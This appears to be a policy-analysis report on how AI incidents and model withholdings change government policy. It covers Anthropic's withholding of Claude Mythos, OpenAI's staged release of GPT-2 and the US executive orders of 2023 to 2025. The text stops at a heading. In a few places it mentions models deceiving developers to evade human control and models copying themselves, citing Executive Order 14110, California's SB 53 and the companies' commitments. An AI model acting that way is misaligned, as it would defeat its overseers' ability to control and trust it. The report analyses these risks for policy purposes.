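# How AI companies' decisions and AI incidents change national policy: the withholding of Claude Mythos and other cases

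## Where US policy stood, and how events change policy

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Until then, the Trump administration had opposed government oversight of AI. Within about two months it asked developers for early access to such models, and then forced two newer Anthropic models offline. No law had required Anthropic to withhold Mythos, and its announcement warned of possible harm rather than reporting harm that had already occurred. The question is whether Anthropic's decision changed the administration's policy and, if so, how.

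Mythos was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers normally sell access to such models soon after finishing them. A withholding is a developer's decision not to make a finished model generally available. A government may learn from a withholding that AI has become more dangerous, but the more familiar way is through an incident, in which an AI system does damage. Political scientists have long studied how oil spills, earthquakes and terrorist attacks change national policy, and their theories are a starting point for studying AI, though they do not fit it perfectly.

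### The American position before April 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order, Executive Order 14110. Among other things, that order had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety-test results. Three days later, Trump issued a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which attributes American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and calls for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It included no new reporting requirement. It did require the president's advisers to identify any action taken under the Biden order that might obstruct the new policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

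In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 90 federal actions, most of them meant to speed up AI development, the building of data centres and the export of American systems. A small part of the plan dealt with danger, and it recommended that the government work with developers to test frontier models for national-security risks, including hacking. The administration had therefore proposed testing more than eight months before Mythos.

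On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that builds on the July plan and aims to limit states' power to make and enforce their own AI rules, according to Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI law (*Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), a litigation task force would challenge state laws in court, officials would list laws that made models alter truthful answers, and states that defied the federal framework could lose federal money, including broadband subsidies. The order also called for draft legislation, which the law firm Moore & Van Allen reports would set a "minimally burdensome" national standard and displace state AI laws except in a few areas, such as child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI.

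An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress overrode them. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). By early 2026, the firmest American duties on frontier developers came from the states, and the federal government was trying to remove state rules.

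The main federal body for testing frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration had founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI could draft standards for others to adopt, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models they chose to share, before or after release. It could also test any model the public could download, as it did in September 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could not demand a model, attach conditions to a release, delay a release or fine anyone.

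The government took a hands-off approach to regulating AI, but not to buying it. Early in 2026, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over how the military could use the company's AI in classified settings. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports that public quarrels and lawsuits followed, and that the government made new deals with rival developers and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries, and its use against Anthropic was unprecedented. At one point the White House considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives great power to whichever agency negotiates the contract, because the contract's terms in effect become the policy of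 the whole administration.

When Anthropic announced Mythos, part of the government was fighting the company in court. That dispute, as well as the model, may have influenced later official moves towards Anthropic, whether friendly or hostile.

### Theories of sudden policy change

Explanations of how events change policy usually begin with John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon set out to explain policymaking under ambiguity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define as a situation where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The book describes three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists develop and keep ready, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of the party balance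 in government, the preferences of interest groups, and the national mood as politicians perceive it. A policy window is a short period when advocates can join the three streams because officials care about a problem, a developed proposal is available, and the politics permit it. If nobody joins them in time, the window closes and the proposal has to wait for another.

According to Kingdon, problems attract attention through indicators (statistics that track a condition), feedback from existing programmes, and focusing events. Figures alone are seldom enough. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kingdon's remark that problems "need a little push". Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to mean a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience.

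The political scientist Thomas Birkland considers this too broad, and in 1997 proposed a stricter definition that researchers could measure. A potential focusing event must meet all of these conditions:

- it is sudden;
- it is relatively rare;
- people can reasonably call it harmful, or say that it reveals the possibility of future harm;
- the harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable area or community of interest;
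- policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. The last condition matters because if everyone hears at once, officials and established lobbies have no head start in deciding what the problem is, and outsiders get a chance to define it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate their policy field. They can also prompt interest groups to act, some to widen the issue and some to contain it.

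An event can draw attention without changing policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings also draw attention, but they do not often lead to policy change, because the subject is bitterly disputed and each side fills the debate with its own version of the problem. In the research that DeLeo and colleagues review, policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, including the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions, rather than after a single event. Even a new law may change little, since many laws passed after disasters only increase funding for existing programmes.

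*Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, by Baumgartner and Jones, follows nuclear power, smoking, car safety and other issues over decades. On most subjects, policy barely moves most of the time because a small circle of institutions and experts controls it, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Its institutional structure limits who takes part, and its supporting idea is tied to a value that no serious politician can contest, such as progress or economic growth. While people accept the idea, outsiders stay away and disturbances die down (negative feedback). When a different view of the subject takes hold, agencies and committees that had shown no interest begin to claim jurisdiction, small disturbances grow (positive feedback), and arrangements that had lasted for decades can collapse quickly. Challengers can succeed by bringing in new participants, without converting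 their adversaries.

After such a burst, policy usually settles around a new point, because the institutions the burst created outlast the enthusiasm. But policy is normally stable for long periods, which *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) describes as "stasis, rather than crisis".

American AI policy in March 2026 did have a supporting idea, which was growth and national leadership. But the hands-off policy was only fifteen months old and had itself abruptly reversed what came before, so it was probably not a stable monopoly. The theory is more useful as a guide to what evidence to look for. If Mythos led people to see frontier models as hacking tools rather than commercial products, one would expect security and intelligence agencies to have begun claiming a share in decisions that technology and commerce officials had been making.

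### Why a withholding fits the definition awkwardly

Withholding a model is rare, and the announcement can be sudden. Birkland's wording includes events that only reveal the possibility of harm, so a withholding can qualify even if it has no victims. But the danger is harder to verify than an oil spill, which anyone can see. At first, the evidence is largely the developer's own account of tests on a system that few outsiders can use, and a developer may gain from a reputation for building powerful models. Officials have to decide whether to believe that account. The possible harm is also not confined to one place, because flaws in widely used software expose almost everybody, though banks or hospitals might count as a community of interest.

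Timing is a greater problem. A company that withholds a model chooses when to announce it and can brief officials beforehand. Those officials can then decide how to interpret the news, and perhaps how to respond, before the public hears anything. If they act quickly, public alarm cannot have prompted them.

The withholding may not even count as sudden. Although COVID-19 profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the national press, DeLeo and colleagues declined to class it as a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because experts had expected a pandemic, it was not confined to one area, and its harms unfolded over a long period. Officials generally learn of such slow problems through indicators. But indicators that accumulate fast enough can force a subject onto the agenda much as a disaster does, as happened with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. The hacking ability of AI models may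 be a similar case. It grew over successive models, and people outside the field may simply have noticed it when a model was withheld.

Kingdon's looser notion probably fits the withholding of a model better than Birkland's. An official who watches a model break into a computer system has had the kind of personal experience Kingdon meant, whether or not the public knows about it.

Official definitions of an AI incident leave a similar gap. Sidhu and colleagues show that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the EU's AI Act both define incidents by harm that has already happened, whereas some public databases also accept near misses. California's law is slightly broader than the EU's because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic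 risk. A company's decision not to release a model would not, on its own, meet any of these legal definitions.

### How often AI incidents lead to new rules

Famous cases make governments seem more responsive than they are, since a case often becomes famous because something changed. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 entries from before December 2024 in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies that volunteers maintain. It found a change of law or policy after 79 of them, or 7.45 percent. Governments and regulators led the change in 54 cases, about 5 percent of all incidents. AI companies had a part in 29, because the category includes firms' internal policies as well as legislation. The changes include both South Korea's ban on possessing or viewing sexually exploitative deepfakes and TikTok's decision to publish its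 privacy policy in Dutch.

Other responses were much more common. The people or firms responsible made a public statement in 51 percent of incidents, and somebody investigated in 34 percent. Governments led 220 investigations, about four for every change of law or policy they led.

To code the incidents, researchers first read through them and drew up a list of ten kinds of response from a sample of 200 that had led to some tangible action. They then gave the summary of each incident and the linked news articles to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, which extracted who had done what and marked whether each kind of response was present. To check the model's output, human coders labelled 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of response. The model's labels matched theirs 87 percent of the time overall and in 19 of 20 cases (95 percent) for law and policy change.

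That is a weak check for such an uncommon outcome. Half of the 20 test cases were positive examples, but the model found a change in only about one in 13 incidents in the full collection. If it wrongly reported a change in just 2 percent of the incidents that had none, those errors would account for about 20 of the 79 changes it found.

News reports favour prominent cases, which probably raises the rate. Legislation is slow, and the count misses any statute passed after the last linked article, which lowers the rate. The count also gives a translated privacy notice the same weight as a criminal law, and it does not record how long any change lasted. It cannot establish cause, because nobody tested whether the same law would have passed without the incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which uses a larger set of 9,705 incident entries, notes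 that a report of a response does not prove that anyone carried it out or that it worked.

Many of the 1,060 incidents were also minor, such as an airline chatbot giving a customer a wrong answer. The 7.45 percent figure is therefore not the probability that an event on the scale of Mythos would lead a national government to change policy. It is still sensible, given that figure, to assume that an event changed little unless the evidence in that case shows otherwise.

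### Four questions for each case

The theories and the base rate suggest four questions to ask about every case, whether a company withheld a model or an AI system caused harm.

1. What was the government's position before the event? The answer needs dates and documents, because officials and journalists tend to describe the earlier position as more extreme, or more settled, than it was.

2. What changed? A speech, an inquiry, a voluntary agreement, an executive order and a statute differ greatly in how far they bind anyone and how easily a successor can undo them. How long the change lasted belongs here as well.

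3. Did officials credit the event? Their statements are the most direct evidence of cause, but not clean evidence. An official may cite a dramatic event to justify something that the government already wanted, or may avoid crediting a company that the government is fighting in court.

4. Was the change already coming? This is usually the hardest to answer, since on Kingdon's account the proposal that passes through a window nearly always existed before the window opened. The July 2025 plan had already recommended testing frontier models for hacking risks, so a later American decision to test them would not show, by its content alone, that Mythos was the cause. Its timing might, or the addition of some power over companies that the plan had not proposed.

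## OpenAI withholds GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, seven years before Mythos, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version because people might misuse it. OpenAI was then an American research laboratory little known outside its field, and its decision apparently didn't change any government's policy. It published the full model within nine months, and models that anyone can use in 2026 write far better than GPT-2 did.

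### What OpenAI built and what it feared

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a passage from the words before it. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 8 million web pages. It had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor and was trained on more than ten times as much data. When a user typed a sentence or two, GPT-2 continued the text, sometimes coherently for a page. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

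AI researchers normally published such models in full so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that the model would make it cheaper.

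The worry had grown inside OpenAI during 2018. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior OpenAI employee whose colleagues advised against a release before the American midterm elections that November. The same employee remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Brexit and being startled by how good the output had become. This was the kind of personal experience Kingdon describes, but it happened to company staff rather than policymakers. In January 2019, Google researchers mentioned realistic long articles as an exciting use of a similar system. OpenAI's staff concluded that others would soon have the same ability, and wanted to frame the discussion first.

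### Nine months of staged release

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May the company described the plan as a "staged release", in which it would publish progressively larger versions and study the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper |
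| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | First version of the follow-up report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI let four outside groups study the larger versions before it released them to the public. Researchers at Cornell University tested how convincing the text was, a terrorism centre at the Middlebury Institute examined its use by extremists, and teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, partners had to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds.

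### What the follow-up report found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence on whether the fears were justified. Most of the team worked at OpenAI and were judging their employer's decision, though the Cornell and Middlebury researchers contributed their own results.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attribute much of the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement.

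The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence about the largest version of GPT-2, because for most of the period the public could download only the smaller ones. The report acknowledges that forum monitoring also misses the groups with the most skill and money, such as state-backed propagandists. It adds that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but doesn't name them or describe what they did. The Middlebury team showed that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning GPT-2 (training it further on a narrower set of texts) on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist material. The resulting models wrote propaganda that largely kept to each ideology.

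The Cornell researchers first tested persuasiveness with hand-picked samples. Readers judged fake news from the 355-million version credible about 66 percent of the time, and fake news from the two larger versions about 75 percent of the time, statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. In a later experiment without human selection, a program cleaned up 300 stories from each of the three largest versions, all continuing the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each version, 200 people rated a story for believability, accuracy and clarity. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The last two did not differ significantly. Many readers complained that the stories lacked logic, and some suspected fake news, but none said that a machine had written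 them.

OpenAI cited the largest model's small lead in score over the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, as a reason to publish it. The argument is reasonable for this last step, but it also shows a weakness of releasing in stages. Each version can look only slightly riskier than the one before, even if the risk increases greatly over the whole series.

GPT-2's text was harder to detect than the detectors' accuracy rates suggest. On an equal mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, a simple classifier was right 88 percent of the time for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74 percent for the largest. A stronger detector, built on another language model, reached about 95 percent on the largest version. But OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need between 99.9 and 99.99 percent, because people wrote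 most of the text online. Suppose that one post in a hundred came from a machine and the detector erred 5 percent of the time on both kinds. In 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so more than four in five of the posts it flagged would be human.

### The quarrel over the decision

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists on condition that they held their stories until the announcement. The Next Web later complained that this had turned a fairly ordinary improvement into a wave of alarming headlines. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) appeared on the day of the announcement. A day later, Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described the academic reaction as largely negative. Critics argued that the model was nothing special and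 that OpenAI could only be withholding it for publicity. Some were also annoyed that reporters had learned of it before other scientists did.

The critics had some grounds to question GPT-2's novelty, because it mostly scaled up known methods. But Shevlane notes that a laboratory can hardly warn that its model has a dangerous new ability without also claiming credit for a breakthrough. Even a sincere warning would therefore probably have drawn accusations of publicity-seeking.

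A more practical objection was that secrecy prevented researchers from finding defences. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington, who led the work on a similar model called Grover, told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was more dangerous than releasing it, because adversaries would eventually build a similar model and nobody would have studied the problem. The work on Grover partly supported this view, since its detector identified text from the Grover models with 92 percent accuracy. But a detector protects people only if online platforms install it and readers care about the result. Shevlane also doubts that publication always helps defenders more than attackers.

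The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. It replied to an earlier essay in the same online magazine and questioned the assumption that wider access to AI is always good. OpenAI defended itself more modestly, calling the decision an experiment and admitting that it might be wrong. It also pointed out that biologists and computer-security researchers had long debated when to publish dangerous work. The senior employee told Shevlane that AI researchers had to change their habits while doing so still seemed like "a big joke", or they would not be ready when it mattered.

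That argument persuaded at least one important opponent. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and intended to publish it. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, explained the risks of disinformation but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, then told him that a habit of caution would be important later, even though this particular model mattered little. Leahy kept his version private. It turned out to be significantly worse than GPT-2, as he acknowledged in *Addendum*.

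The argument for setting a norm early does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. As a result, the lack of visible misuse could not refute the argument, but the argument also gave governments little reason to act at the time.

### How long the restriction held

Several companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face declined to release a larger model before OpenAI did, and Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters but published only the code. The Israeli company AI21 also held back its larger models, although it thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated.

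Other groups released their models. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million version, two graduate students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to reproduce. The students had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google and said they had wasted most of it. One of them thought that someone patient could replicate the model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a model of 1.6 billion parameters. The withholding itself caused some of this resistance, since both the Grover team and the Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get the access they needed.

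Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it delayed a malicious user's access to a comparable model by four to seven months. In November OpenAI presented the final release as the completion of its original plan, although larger models were already available. The senior employee conceded to Shevlane that their availability had contributed to the decision.

### Why governments did nothing

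OpenAI tried to interest governments. Its announcement urged them to monitor AI's social effects and measure its progress more systematically, and a footnote suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misuse. During 2019 its staff spoke with defence and intelligence policymakers, and Clark gave a talk at the US Global Engagement Center, a federal office that worked against foreign disinformation. In June OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text. *OpenAI* (2019), from ACM SIGAI, a professional association of AI researchers, connected the decision to withhold GPT-2 to the choice between regulation and self-regulation.

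No new rule appears to have followed. OpenAI's timeline of the first six months lists the testimony but no law, executive order or testing requirement, and the November report describes contacts with officials but mentions no government measure. Neither document surveyed the world's governments, so both could have missed a minor measure. Congress was already concerned about deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), so it would be hard to credit any later measure on synthetic media to GPT-2 in particular.

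President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on maintaining American leadership in AI, on 11 February 2019, three days before OpenAI's announcement, so the order was not a response to it. The order does show that the government's position beforehand was to promote the technology. There is little to report on the other three questions this report asks of each case. Officials listened, but there was no evident policy change that they could have credited to GPT-2 or that earlier plans could explain.

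The kind of harm probably explains much of this. Fake reviews, spam and propaganda would have harmed everyone who reads the internet a little, so no definable community, in Birkland's sense, would have had a strong reason to demand protection. GPT-2 also did not threaten any government-run system. Private companies had the most useful defences, because online platforms already looked for spam and disinformation using clues such as the number of accounts sharing an internet address. These clues work whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

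Officials also lacked a developed proposal. OpenAI's request for monitoring named no agency, budget or legal power, and the discussion among specialists concerned how researchers should govern themselves. More concrete ideas came later. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), for example, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors help decide who should test a model before its general release. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream contained little that a willing official could have used in 2019, and the public disagreement among experts gave politicians an easy reason to wait.

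Replication is a less complete explanation because nobody published a full-sized equivalent until August, after six months of inaction. The expectation of replication may have mattered earlier, since OpenAI had admitted from the first day that other researchers could reproduce its work, and government restrictions on one American laboratory would have achieved little. By November the replicas were public, OpenAI had reported no strong evidence of misuse, and the company had lifted the only restriction officials could have supported.

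## The 2023 voluntary commitments and the order that followed

In 2023 the US government went from issuing mostly non-binding guidance on AI to requiring reports from the companies that built the largest models. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot, on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By the end of October, President Biden had obtained safety promises from fifteen companies and signed an order that turned part of those promises into a legal duty. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

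OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 did far more to interest officials in AI than its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. Neither a withheld model nor a single accident prompted the 2023 voluntary commitments and the order that followed.

### From public alarm to the White House

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It also called for new regulators, official tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated content, outside audits and legal liability for harm. Hundreds of prominent people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds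 of signatories in open letter*, and the number of signatures eventually passed 31,000. No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one.

In May, Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity.

On 16 May a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two other witnesses. The hearing's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), begins with Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, playing a computer-made copy of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and had to do better on AI. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the hearing could not have happened a year earlier because the technology had not yet "burst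 into public consciousness".

The witnesses agreed that government should act, but disagreed on how. Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted independent scientists to examine systems before their wide release, much as in a clinical trial. According to the law firm Pillsbury, several senators supported a federal AI agency, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Durbin also warned that the Senate was designed to slow things down.

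Two weeks later, on 30 May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not signed, and cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not ask laboratories to give anything up or propose any other measure, which probably made it easier for their chief executives to sign.

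It is hard to tell how much either letter influenced the White House. Its September list of steps taken that year included the meetings with executives and outside experts but neither letter. Later policy did include watermarks and the tracking of computing clusters, which one of the letters had proposed, but other people were proposing them too. There is stronger evidence, from the senators' remarks, that the release of ChatGPT put the subject on the agenda.

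### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table compares the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) with the duties that Biden's order placed on developers three months later. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. A model's weights are the numbers someone would need to copy it.

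| Promise in July | Matching duty on developers in October |
|---|---|
| Red-team major new models, using both staff and outside experts | Report test results to the government |
| Work towards sharing information about dangers with other companies and governments | Report to the government only |
| Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Report who holds the weights and how the company protects them |
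| Reward outsiders who find flaws | None |
| Develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images | None |
| Publish each major model's abilities, limits and suitable uses | None |
| Prioritise research on bias, privacy and other social risks | None |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | None |

Companies promised to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, control physical equipment, or copy themselves. Other promises were vaguer, using verbs such as "prioritize" and "work toward", so it would be difficult to show that a company had broken them.

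The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than the current frontier, which then included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable. It aimed the promises at the newest dangers but exempted every product already on sale. If the frontier moved with each new release, a company could also argue that a model that only matched the best competing model was not covered.

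O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out that the commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* described them as unenforceable and quoted Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who called them a "small but positive first step".

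The administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. On 12 September eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was coming.

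### How the order created a reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October. He needed a power that Congress had already granted to impose requirements on private companies, so he used the Defense Production Act. This law lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence and gives him broad power to demand information from companies.

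Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Anthropic withheld Mythos in 2026 because of the second ability.

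Nobody can measure such abilities before a model exists, so the order used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. Until Commerce chose a better test, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

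Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models. Real training is slower, so the two thresholds together would let officials see both the models and the clusters that could produce them within weeks or months.

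A developer above the threshold had to disclose its training plans, its security measures, who possessed the weights, and its red-team results. It did not need permission to train or release anything, and the order gave Commerce no power to stop a release. The order also did not set a testing standard immediately. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, had written guidance, a company had to report the results of the relevant tests it had conducted, so one that had done little testing would have had few results to report.

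The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed a permanent system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, companies would notify BIS of any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions, which they would have 30 days to answer. The answers would be confidential.

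BIS justified the proposal mainly by the needs of the defence industry. It wanted to know whether American models would be available for military products, whether they were reliable and secure enough for that use, and whether enemies could turn them into weapons. This reasoning followed from the statute, which concerns industrial capacity and was not meant as a general AI safety law.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all, or virtually all, models then in use had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The rule was therefore mostly preparation for later models. That was sensible if the aim was early warning, but it left little time before the 2024 election to show that the system was useful.

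### What applied only to federal agencies

Most of the order consisted of instructions to the government itself, and the AGORA database classifies it that way. Among the instructions on safety and security:

- NIST had to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming, and start work on measuring dangerous capabilities.
- The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear, biological or chemical threats.
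- Agencies that regulate critical infrastructure had to assess each year how AI might make it more vulnerable.
- The departments of Defense and Homeland Security had to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government software.
- Homeland Security had to study AI's potential to help produce weapons of mass destruction and recommend any oversight of models that it thought necessary.

Some of these tasks could have led to duties for companies. For example, agencies were to consider making the infrastructure guidelines compulsory, and Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large, potentially dangerous models. But each step required further work by an agency, which a new president could stop.

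### Cancelled in a day

A valid executive order has the force of law, but a president can generally repeal any predecessor's order without asking Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) illustrates this with a rule requiring federal contractors to tell employees they don't have to join a union. George H. W. Bush introduced it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009.

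On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order as one item in a list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The opening of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and does not mention AI. The administration gave its reasons on AI three days later, in the replacement order. The revocation is therefore poor evidence that officials had examined the reporting system and found it did not work.

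It did remove the instruction that system was based on. BIS had only proposed its permanent rule and appears never to have issued a final one. A final rule might have lasted longer, because an agency normally needs a new rulemaking to repeal one. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, published when Trump first succeeded Obama, explained that how easily a president can change a policy depends on whether it is an order, a policy statement or a rule.

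The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could use the same power again. Trump also told Congress that the national emergency over malicious hacking remained in force. Obama had declared that emergency in 2015, and Biden's AI order had built on it.

The AI Safety Institute also stayed open, since closing it would have taken a separate decision. Under its new name, CAISI, it became the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and focused more on national security and American competitiveness and less on safety in general.

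The companies' promises did not depend on the order, and by their own terms they still applied after January 2025 because no federal regulation covering the same issues had come into force. But the administration that had obtained them was gone, and its successor had no evident interest in checking whether the companies kept them. That left reputation, pressure from customers and staff, and the companies' own policies to keep the companies to their promises. Consumer-protection law might have applied to a company that lied to customers about its safety tests, but not to one that openly dropped a promise.

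### How much the alarm achieved

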